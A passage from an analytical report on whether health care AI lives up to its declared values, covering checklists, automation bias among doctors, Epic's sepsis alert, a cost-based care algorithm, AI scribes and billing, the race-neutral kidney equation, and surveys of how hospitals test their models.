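Training could also account for some of the difference. Ontario did not require formal team training. Apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies with the largest benefits combined the checklist with team training or a longer series of checklists. In *Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System*, a non-randomised trial covering 9,009 procedures, complications fell when hospitals added a checklist for the period before surgery. However, 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals had some special programme or education when they introduced the checklist.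 Training therefore explains some of the difference only if Ontario's was worse, which the study did not measure.

The early results may also have been inflated, because the eight hospitals had no comparison group and people often work better when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). At one hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, even though staff were already carrying out all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients and that figure did not change. The drop is hard to explain by the list's practical steps alone, but either better communication or the extra attention could explain it.

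Weak study design cannot be the whole explanation, because complications also fell in the Norwegian trial. Its main result excludes operations in which staff skipped part of the checklist, which could exaggerate the benefit. But when Haugen and colleagues counted every operation after the checklist was introduced, complications fell by 7.5 percentage points instead of 8.4. The trial's main weakness is that it randomised only five specialties. Orthopaedic operations also rose from 33% of the total to 55% between the two phases, although the benefit remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

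Finally, Ontario's patients had less to gain. About 61% of the procedures did not involve a hospital stay, and a fifth were on the eye. Before the checklist, 0.71% of patients died, compared with 2.1% at the four poorer sites in the eight-hospital study. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found that deaths fell significantly in three-quarters of the studies from developing countries but in none of those from developed countries.

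Low risk explains the results for deaths better than those for complications, since complications fell in Norway, which is also a rich country. Even among Ontario's emergency patients, the death rate fell only from 4.5% before the checklist to 4.1% after it, a change that was not statistically significant. Superficial use seems the most likely explanation for what low risk does not explain, although the evidence for it comes mostly from outside Ontario. The public could learn almost nothing from Ontario's near-perfect compliance figures about whether surgery had become safer.

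### Checklists for AI ethics

The surgical checklist includes visible actions, such as counting sponges, while checklists for AI ethics mostly ask people to think, which is harder to observe. In *Adressing the Value of Checklists in AI Ethics Training*, Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2025) defend a list of open-ended questions they designed for people working on AI in health care. They argue that it promotes reflection instead of box-ticking because users must select the most relevant concerns and then discuss which are serious. In their training sessions, an hour was typically enough to list five to ten questions about a particular use of AI.

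This is some evidence that the list helps people raise issues, but the sessions had no comparison group. Trainees with a blank sheet of paper might have listed as many issues. The sessions also cannot show whether anyone later changed an AI tool because of a question on the list.

Ning, Teixayavong and colleagues (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence and ethical considerations in health care*, built a checklist that journals, funders and regulators could use to improve how research reports ethical issues. They based it on a review of 193 articles. Of the 29 articles about ethical problems that language models cause, 13 proposed no solution. The checklist can expose such gaps, but a researcher could still complete it by describing a risk to privacy and doing nothing to reduce it.

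Neither paper has data on patient outcomes, but a trial designed like the Norwegian one could collect them. A hospital group could introduce an ethics checklist to its departments in random order. It could then track patient outcomes and count how many AI tools each department changed, delayed or rejected, rather than repeat Ontario's mistake of counting completed checklists.

### Doctors who review AI advice

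Many organisations promise that a person will check what an AI recommends. This safeguard depends on the person noticing when the AI is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it, makes that less likely.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem reliable. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

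| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong AI suggestion. The exact figures may not apply to ordinary practice, because the AI was simulated and the researchers chose how often it made mistakes. The table also does not show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a study that made this comparison with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they had been without AI.

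Training doctors to use AI does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which AI-trained doctors could choose whether to consult a language model. One group received only error-free recommendations, and the other received some wrong ones. AI-Rx, a health care newsletter, gives figures that appear to come from this trial. The error-free group scored 84.9%, and the group exposed to errors scored 14 percentage points lower. The newsletter attributes the drop to "AI exposure", but if the figures do come from this trial, both groups had AI advice. The 14 points would then measure the harm done by the errors, and doctors without AI might have scored higher or lower than 84.9%.

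*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of an AI's advice do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, even though they give a doctor reasons to check. This is plausible, because a language model can give a fluent reason for a wrong diagnosis as easily as for a right one. A vendor that adds explanations may therefore make human review look more thorough without making it more accurate.

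Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Half of the doctors used their usual methods alone, and the other half also used a language model.

Doctors were randomly assigned to work with or without the model. The median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it evidently did not use much of the help it could offer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later trial of GPT-4 on patient care tasks found a modest improvement. Together, these trials suggest that doctors do not simply obey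 AI advice, but have trouble telling good advice from bad.

Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. In the trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. The researchers also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. These results are good evidence against wholesale copying, but the analysis did not test how doctors responded to wrong advice, and a few copied errors would be hard to see among so many notes.

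### When approval becomes routine

Reviewers seem most likely to catch an error when they have experience and can check the advice for themselves. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A radiologist can look at the mammogram again. A doctor who would have to reread 200 pages of records to check a risk score, or an insurer's doctor with a long queue of refusals to sign, has more reason to approve the output without checking it.

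Routine approval also works most of the time, which makes it hard to resist. Imagine an AI that makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who approves all of them without looking is right 95% of the time. If reviewers corrected errors at the rates in the mammogram experiment, and never overruled correct advice, the results would look like this:

| Reviewer | Errors caught, out of 50 | Recommendations approved |
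|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50 | 95.0% |
| Very experienced | about 23 | 97.7% |
| Inexperienced | about 10 | 99.0% |
| Never looks | 0 | 100% |

The approval rates differ by only five percentage points, although one reviewer catches every error and another catches none. An auditor who did not know how many recommendations were wrong could not tell from a 98% approval rate whether the reviewer was catching errors. The auditor would learn more by giving reviewers invented cases with known errors and counting how many they catch.

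### How customers judge a false claim

Organisations have less reason to make a false claim if customers punish it. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, tested this with 401 Americans and an invented health insurer. Participants read that the insurer claimed either to use AI or not to use it. They then imagined falling ill and finding that the insurer covered less than they had expected, and learned whether it had really used AI to calculate their coverage. Their average attitudes to the company, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

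| | The insurer used AI | The insurer did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| It claimed to use AI | 2.49 | 2.44 |
| It claimed not to use AI | 2.12 | 3.39 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compared each dishonest insurer with the honest one that had made the same claim. Falsely boasting about AI use made almost no difference (2.44 against 2.49), but falsely denying it made a large one (2.12 against 3.39). People also felt more betrayed by the false denial and were less willing to renew their policy. They concluded that consumers punish companies for hiding AI use but not for exaggerating it.

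The same scores can also be read as showing that falsely claiming to use AI hurt an insurer more than falsely denying it. Among insurers that did not use AI, the one that falsely claimed to use it scored 0.95 points lower than the honest one. Among those that did use AI, the one that denied it scored only 0.37 points lower. Both comparisons mix the effect of lying with a dislike of AI in health insurance, since the only insurer that did noticeably better than the rest neither used AI nor claimed to. The safer conclusion is that people dislike an insurer's use of AI and dislike it more when the insurer has denied it.

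The experiment used one fictional company, and participants spent no money. The researchers also told them the truth, whereas a real patient whose insurer falsely denies using AI may never find out, and would then have no reason to leave.

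## What happened when clinical AI tools were put to use

Experiments with invented insurers and written cases leave out real clinical care. Four changes to American health care have been in place long enough for researchers to compare the declared value with practice: an alert for sepsis, an algorithm that picks patients for extra help, software that writes doctors' notes, and a new equation for kidney function. For each, the questions are whether the value was specific enough to be violated, whether someone presented it as met, whether decisions changed, and who benefited.

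### Epic's sepsis alert

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and about one in three patients who die in hospital has it. Epic, the health-record vendor, offers hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital sets. Epic's information sheet listed the model's accuracy, measured as area under the curve (AUC), as 76% to 83%. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Scoring patients at random would give an AUC of about 50%.

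*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) evaluated Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 63%. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had treated most of the flagged patients with sepsis promptly without the model's help. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 patients it flagged.

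Much of the gap between 63% and Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model tested that way gets credit for flagging cases a doctor already suspects. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance in a later Michigan study, which used only data from before patients had received any test or treatment for sepsis.

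Epic disputed the 2021 results. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid response team, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of cases. The threshold cannot explain the low AUC, because the AUC takes every threshold into account. Epic argued more convincingly that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. A hospital could reasonably decide that finding one such patient is worth 38 checks.

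A small randomised trial suggests that the alert could change care if someone was ready to act on it. From August to December 2019, MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, sent alerts about some emergency patients to their clinicians and a pharmacist, and silenced the alerts for 313 others. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. Over the next four weeks, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others. The trial can't separate the model's contribution from the pharmacist's, but it measured patient outcomes, which the Michigan study did not.

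In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses an international definition of sepsis and can learn from each hospital's own records. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it had started work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan researchers' paper came out, so the paper may not have prompted the improvement.

Two large studies evaluated the new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version silently on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham.

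| Evaluation | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–2019 | 63% | 33% | 12% |
| Version 1, four health systems | 65–84% | 60% | 7–14% |
| Version 2, same four systems | 82–92% | 60% | 13–26% |
| Version 2, Mass General Brigham | 89% | 82% | 11% |

The last two columns depend on the threshold, which the four-system study set so that each version caught 60% of cases. Compared this way, the second version was clearly better at every site. Its AUC was also close to the 83% to 86% that Epic had reported. But the 60% figure overstates the share of cases caught, because it leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, whom the model cannot score reliably. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of the total.

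False alarms remain a problem. Staff in the four systems would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found about 24 false alerts for every true one at another site. Neither of the two large evaluations measured whether the second version saved lives.

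Epic's accuracy claim was specific enough to test, and it failed under a more clinically useful definition of sepsis. Epic presumably benefited from the claim, since the model helped sell a record system that more than half of American hospitals use. But the alert did change decisions at MetroHealth, so it had a practical effect in at least one place. The charge of value-washing better fits a hospital that advertised early detection and switched on the alert but gave nobody the job of responding to it.

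### An algorithm that measured need by cost

Many American hospitals run care-management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to help choose who gets them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used tool at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Its stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but it calculated each patient's likely medical costs for the following year.

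The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. It referred others above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them. The software did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059, so anyone who checked only the costs would have judged the software fair.

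At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients were sicker than White patients, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues traced this difference to spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Likely reasons include trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

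Suppose two hypothetical patients have the same four conditions, and the cutoff for a place is $12,000. The White patient sees every specialist, so their care costs $13,000 and they get a place. The Black patient misses some appointments because they cannot take time off work, so their care costs $11,200 and they do not get a place. The software predicted both costs perfectly, but it treated the Black patient's difficulty in getting care as a sign of needing less care.

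The researchers then simulated a correction. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures are often quoted as the effect of fixing the algorithm, but they describe an ideal that no available software achieved. The researchers also trained three real models, identical except for what they predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients each ranked highest:

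| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the proxy from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model selected. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that joined the programme partly to save money. A declared value such as "need" can hide this kind of conflict.

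Doctors had the final say over most places in the program, but they corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the sickest patients at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

When the researchers contacted the software's maker, it repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients in that data had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new index that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This test used stored data and did not measure how many more Black patients got a nurse.

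The public reply was less cooperative. In October 2019 New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, to show that the software was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth answered that the research had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). The answer was accurate, but it left out what hospitals were using the scores for. At least one competitor, the actuarial firm Milliman, tested two of its own models against the same definition of bias in 2020 and reported finding no bias.

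Data can test whether the sickest patients come first, and here the data showed that they did not. This was more than an empty promise, because the software changed decisions by applying a different value from the one declared. The maker's willingness to repeat the analysis suggests an honest mistake, and using cost as a measure of need was standard across the industry. Since 2019, however, a company that has seen these results and still sells a cost score as a measure of need can no longer claim ignorance.

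### AI scribes and the time they save

An AI scribe listens to a patient's visit and drafts the doctor's note. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says scribes can reduce doctors' documentation time, make room for more appointments, and improve staff and patient satisfaction. Vendors make a different pitch to finance departments. Health policy researchers quoted in *AI scribes boost physician RVUs* (2026) say vendors often market scribes as a route to "higher-intensity billing", and HLTH (2026) mentions one vendor that advertises about $13,000 a year in recovered revenue per clinician.

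AI scribes do appear to benefit doctors. In a randomised trial of 238 physicians in 14 specialties, Lukac and colleagues compared two scribes with usual care. Task load scores, on a scale from 0 to 400, fell by 39.9 points with one product and 31.7 with the other. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, an August 2026 review that describes the trial, found only one other randomised trial among its 13 studies of scribes. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reported that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. However, the study had no comparison group, and clinicians may feel better for a month after receiving any new tool.

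Evidence that AI scribes save time is weaker. The review's pooled estimate was a small saving, but its margin of error ranged from a large saving to a moderate increase in time spent. Doctors can find editing a note less tiring than writing one and still spend as long on it.

Doctors may not spend any time they save on the patient in the room. UCSF, the University of California's medical campus in San Francisco, found that doctors who adopted scribes saw 0.80 more patients a week, an increase of 2.8%, and billed 1.81 more relative value units a week (a measure of doctors' work used for payment). Extra appointments benefit people who are waiting to be seen, but that is a different benefit from a longer or more attentive visit. In the six-system study, which had no comparison group, clinicians did report paying more focused attention to patients.

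The financial gains are easier to find. In *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, Bruce (2026) reports a Peterson Health Technology Institute analysis in which one health system earned an extra $1,004 per provider each month, or about $12,000 a year, close to what the vendor advertised. At Riverside Health in Virginia, clinicians using an AI scribe recorded 14% more of the diagnoses that raise payments for sicker patients, according to Digital Health Insights.

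Billing may rise because AI scribes record work that doctors used to leave out of their notes, so an increase does not prove that anyone cheated. For example, a doctor who treats a patient's diabetes, blood pressure and depression in one visit may once have been too tired to write down all three. If the scribe records them, the higher bill is accurate, although the care is the same as before. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* favours this explanation for a shift towards more expensive visit codes at six large health systems between 2018 and 2024. The period starts well before today's scribes existed, so other causes must account for part of the shift. UCSF also found that insurers did not reject a larger share of claims from doctors with scribes, which suggests the notes met the insurers' rules.

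Insurers suspect that related AI tools, which search hospital records for diagnoses to add to a claim, are inflating bills. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a group of American health insurers, estimated that a rise in patients recorded as complex had cost its members $942 million from 2023 to 2025. About 70% of that came from secondary diagnoses, some of which, such as anaemia after major bowel surgery, a tool can derive from a single laboratory result. The association found no matching change in the care patients received, as Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026) recounts.

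The insurers pay these bills, so they have an interest in blaming the hospitals. The hospital association replied that the analysis lacked context, and its fact sheet cites an ageing population and hospitals' legal duty to code correctly. Ageing is too gradual to explain a sharp rise in two or three years, but more complete records could. The makers of billing tools blame the payment system, according to LaPointe (2026) in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. They have a point, because the payment rules decide how much an extra diagnosis is worth. Settling the argument would require someone to read the charts, because claims data alone do not show whether the anaemia was real or whether software suggested the code.

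Hospitals, vendors and many doctors gain from AI scribes, while insurers and some patients pay more. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, one analyst warns that patients will see higher bills without necessarily getting more or better care. Decent evidence supports the promise to doctors. A hospital is value-washing if it promises "more time for patients" to win their trust, but fills the saved minutes with other work and never measures how long visits last. A promise of two extra minutes per visit would be much easier to check.

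### The kidney equation and the transplant list

The race adjustment in the old kidney equation, described earlier as a sincere attempt that failed, is also the best example of a declared value that changed practice. In the United States, people with advanced kidney disease can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below (in millilitres of blood filtered per minute, adjusted for body size). One common equation from 2009 multiplied the result for Black patients by 1.159, so a Black patient who would otherwise have scored 18 scored 20.9 and could not start building up waiting time.

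The reform began with a task force, a kind of body that often produces only a statement. The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology had set it up, and it recommended the race-free equation. In 2021 it called for laboratories to adopt the equation immediately, according to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*. A hospital could still have praised the recommendation and kept its old equation.

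In 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the national rules for transplants, required transplant programmes to use race-neutral estimates of kidney function for all new registrations. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that this did not help Black patients already on the list, who might have joined it years late because of the old race-based equation. The network therefore also required transplant centres to recalculate these patients' kidney function and correct their waiting time.

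*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* tracked corrections to patients' waiting times at one centre up to April 2024. Of 274 eligible Black patients, 109 had their waiting time corrected. They gained 298.5 years in total, an average of 2.7 years per patient. A few very large corrections, including one of 21 years, raised the average, and half of the patients gained 1.7 years or less.

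The other 165 patients got nothing, 104 of them because they did not have the old laboratory results needed to prove when their kidney function had fallen below the threshold. Another 26 had already received a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died. Patients who had little contact with doctors before starting dialysis probably have the fewest records, so the correction may have missed some of the people the health system had served worst.

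These results come from one centre and are for waiting time, not transplants. The rule created no new kidneys, so moving one patient up the list moves others down. Still, it corrected the distortion that the old equation had caused in patients' places in the queue.

Several features made this declaration hard to satisfy with paperwork. The rule banned a specific calculation, so programmes could not comply just by "considering" fairness. It applied to every transplant programme, so none could gain an advantage by not complying. The estimate fed directly into a decision, since a corrected date changes a patient's position on the list without anyone having to read a label or respond to an alert. The rule also addressed past harm, so centres had to review their lists patient by patient. By contrast, the maker of the care-management software could choose whether to adopt a better index, and a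 hospital with a sepsis alert can ignore it.

Few clinical values are as easy to write into a rule as this one, because the transplant network controlled a single national list and researchers already had a replacement equation. No comparable body controls, for example, how long a doctor talks to a patient.

### What a poor result leaves open

Most studies of clinical AI measure the tool's output, such as how often an alert is right. To learn whether care changed, researchers need to compare similar patients treated with and without the tool, as in the MetroHealth trial. A before-and-after comparison is weaker, but it can still detect a change in deaths, which a study of accuracy alone cannot. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model* compared the 705 days before the introduction of COMPOSER, a rival to Epic's model, with the 145 days afterwards. After adjusting for other influences,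 it found that deaths among sepsis patients were 1.9 percentage points lower than expected, though other improvements at the hospital in the same months may explain the difference.

A tool can also look bad because of where it is used. In a study of nine hospitals, Epic's first model did worse at those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A low rate of sepsis can also make an alert look bad, because flags are right less often where the disease is rarer, as in the earlier fairness example. A buyer at a hospital with few sepsis cases might accuse the vendor of lying when the failure was that nobody had tested the alert locally.

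A poor result therefore shows that a promise was not kept in one place, under one definition. To call it value-washing, a critic would also have to show that someone kept benefiting from the promise after they had reason to doubt it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 health care organisations were still using Epic's first model. Some may have found, like MetroHealth, that it helped their patients. An organisation that never checked, but still tells the public that it uses AI to monitor patients for sepsis, would find it much harder to defend itself against the charge of value-washing.

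## What hospital staff and developers report

The American Hospital Association regularly surveys hospitals about their information technology, and in 2023 and 2024 it asked whether they tested their predictive tools on their own patients' data. It asks the person who knows most about the hospital's technology, typically the chief information officer, to answer. Local tests matter because a tool can work at one hospital and fail at another, as Epic's first sepsis model did.

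### How many hospitals test their tools

Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers from 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works. Of the hospitals with models, 61% said they had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Nong told Tradeoffs (2025), a health policy news outlet, that hospitals widely use predictive models but do not widely evaluate them for bias.

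Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 44% of hospitals tested their models for bias in 2023. That figure seems to cover only hospitals that tested most or all of their models, and another 29% tested some or a few. By 2024, the share testing most or all had risen to 57%.

The 2024 figures varied widely between hospitals:

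| Hospitals using predictive AI | Tested most or all models for accuracy | Tested most or all models for bias | Monitored most or all models after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |

Nearly all the progress on testing for bias came from hospitals in larger systems, where the share that tested rose from 46% to 62% in a year. Among independent hospitals, it rose from 30% to 31%. Money and expertise probably explain part of this gap. Healthcare Dive reports that in the 2023 data, hospitals with high operating margins and those that built their own models were more likely to test. Hospitals that relied on models from their health-record vendor tested less, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not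 enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

A small hospital may also have too few patients to test an alert for bias. Suppose it treats 20 patients with sepsis from one ethnic minority in a year, and its alert catches 12 of them, or 60%. With so few cases, the alert's true detection rate for that group could plausibly be between about 40% and 80%. Even conscientious staff could miss a serious bias or see one that does not exist. The hospital would need to pool its data with other hospitals.

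The share of for-profit hospitals testing for accuracy was identical to the share testing for bias in both 2023, when each was 85%, and 2024. This may be because a few large chains gave the same answers for all their hospitals.

The totals also depend on which hospitals researchers count. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the same 2024 survey but included hospitals whose models ran outside the health record. They found that 53% tested most or all of their models for bias, and that about a third of hospitals with predictive models did none of the three checks on most of their models. Of those hospitals, 28% were already using generative AI, the kind that writes notes and messages. Hospitals with thorough checks were more likely to be planning to adopt generative AI within a year than to be using it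 already, perhaps because careful hospitals take longer to adopt it.

Hospital use of generative AI has grown quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals in 2025. They found that 81% used some kind of AI and 77% used generative AI. The 2024 question covered only generative AI built into the health record, use of which rose from 32% that year to 61% in 2025.

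In the same comparison, the share of hospitals with predictive AI built into the record appears to fall from 71% to 57%. Hospitals are unlikely to have removed that many tools in a year, so changes in the questions and in how the researchers counted probably explain much of the drop. Richwine and colleagues give no testing rates, so the latest national figures on testing come from mid-2024. But hospitals will have to do more of their own checking once the federal label requirement ends.

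### Why a committee is not evidence of testing

In 2024, 66% of hospitals with predictive AI said a dedicated committee or task force was accountable for evaluating it, and only 3% named nobody. Of the same hospitals, 57% had tested most or all of their models for bias. So at least 40% (97% minus 57%) had somebody accountable but did not report testing most of their models.

Hospitals were asked who is accountable for evaluating models, and a hospital could truthfully name a committee that has never tested one and only meets four times a year to read vendors' brochures. To test a sepsis alert, someone has to collect the records of past patients, decide which of them had sepsis, run the alert on those records, and compare the cases it missed across patient groups. Someone also needs the authority to switch the alert off if the results are bad.

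The "don't know" answers are another reason for doubt. When asked about testing for bias, 21% of hospitals did not know whether they had done any, and about 5% said they had tested none of their models. For accuracy, 15% did not know and about 3% said none. The person who knows most about a hospital's technology should have heard if a committee had tested its tools. Some of these hospitals may belong to systems that test centrally, but others may have answered "don't know" because it is more comfortable than "none".

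About three-quarters of hospitals named more than one accountable party. Chang and colleagues compare this with banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors act as three lines of defence against a faulty model. This works if each line checks the model itself, but each may assume another has done so, a problem some product managers in technology companies describe.

### Who decides inside technology companies

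Product managers coordinate the engineers, designers and others who build a product, and set their priorities. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2026), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, mostly at technology companies, about using generative AI responsibly. They also surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries.

One interviewee, identified as Peter, said that so many teams and so much bureaucracy were involved before a launch that "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Another, Jae, said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". A manager in Jae's position may therefore lose a promotion by holding back a product for more tests instead of assuming that somebody else ran them.

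Earlier research had looked at the staff whose job is ethics, whom Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd called "ethics owners" in 2019. A 2023 paper by Ali and colleagues, which Smith and colleagues quote, found that such staff spent much of their time negotiating with product managers for resources and presenting ethics work as a way to improve the product. The paper's subtitle refers to "the individualization of risk", meaning that employees who press a company to follow its published principles risk their own careers. If an ethicist delays a symptom checker by six weeks and prevents a harmful answer, the delay is on record but nobody sees the harm it prevented.

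The two groups also disagree about who has the power. Ethicists and engineers tend to see product managers as the decision-makers, but the product managers said they mostly upheld standards set by senior management. They may have been modest, or passing on the blame. Their account also fits the idea of ethics suppression, in which reviewers keep their posts but cannot change a product.

In the survey, about 80% of respondents had taken at least one step to use AI responsibly. The most common steps were ones that a person could take alone with few resources. For example, 47% had considered and protected data privacy, whereas 30% had tested for bias, 25% had audited a tool and 14% had deliberately tried to make a system misbehave (adversarial testing). People whose employers offered clear incentives were more likely to report the steps that needed more resources.

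Smith and colleagues argue that ethics washing lies in the gap between policy and regular practice, and that no single activity, such as publishing principles, is washing in itself. One interviewee's company had narrowed that gap with a tool that records where each product's data came from and on what terms. Each approved request gets a number, which goes into the product's record so that security or compliance staff can check it later, as they could not if the company had only declared respect for privacy.

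This test is useful because employees can apply it without guessing at anyone's motives. But an organisation would also pass if its routine achieved nothing, as when a hospital tells every patient about its AI but offers no alternative.

Smith and colleagues say that company policies and similar conditions make some practices up to 14 times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the share of people who follow a practice rises by less. If 5% of people without a policy did adversarial testing, multiplying their odds by 14.4 would raise the share to about 43%, which is between eight and nine times as many.

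The comparison also cannot show that the policy caused the testing. A company that tests its products may write a policy describing what it already does. The same person also reported both the policy and the testing. McNamara and colleagues assigned a code of ethics at random and found that it made no significant difference to people's choices. The two results are compatible if written principles matter only when managers provide time, money and rewards for following them. The product managers said much the same, but neither study tested this explanation.

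The choice of respondents may have made the findings more favourable. Google funded the research, and a large Californian technology company sent the call for interviewees to its employees and partners, though it did not see their answers. Some interviewees then recommended others, which tends to bring in people who already care about the subject. Only about half of the survey's 303 respondents described themselves as product managers, and about 17 worked in health care.

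Some of the survey's answers also conflict. About 77% of respondents named a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like as a challenge, but 27% ticked "none" for challenges. These add up to more than 100%, so either some people ticked both or one figure is wrong.

### How health AI developers weigh values

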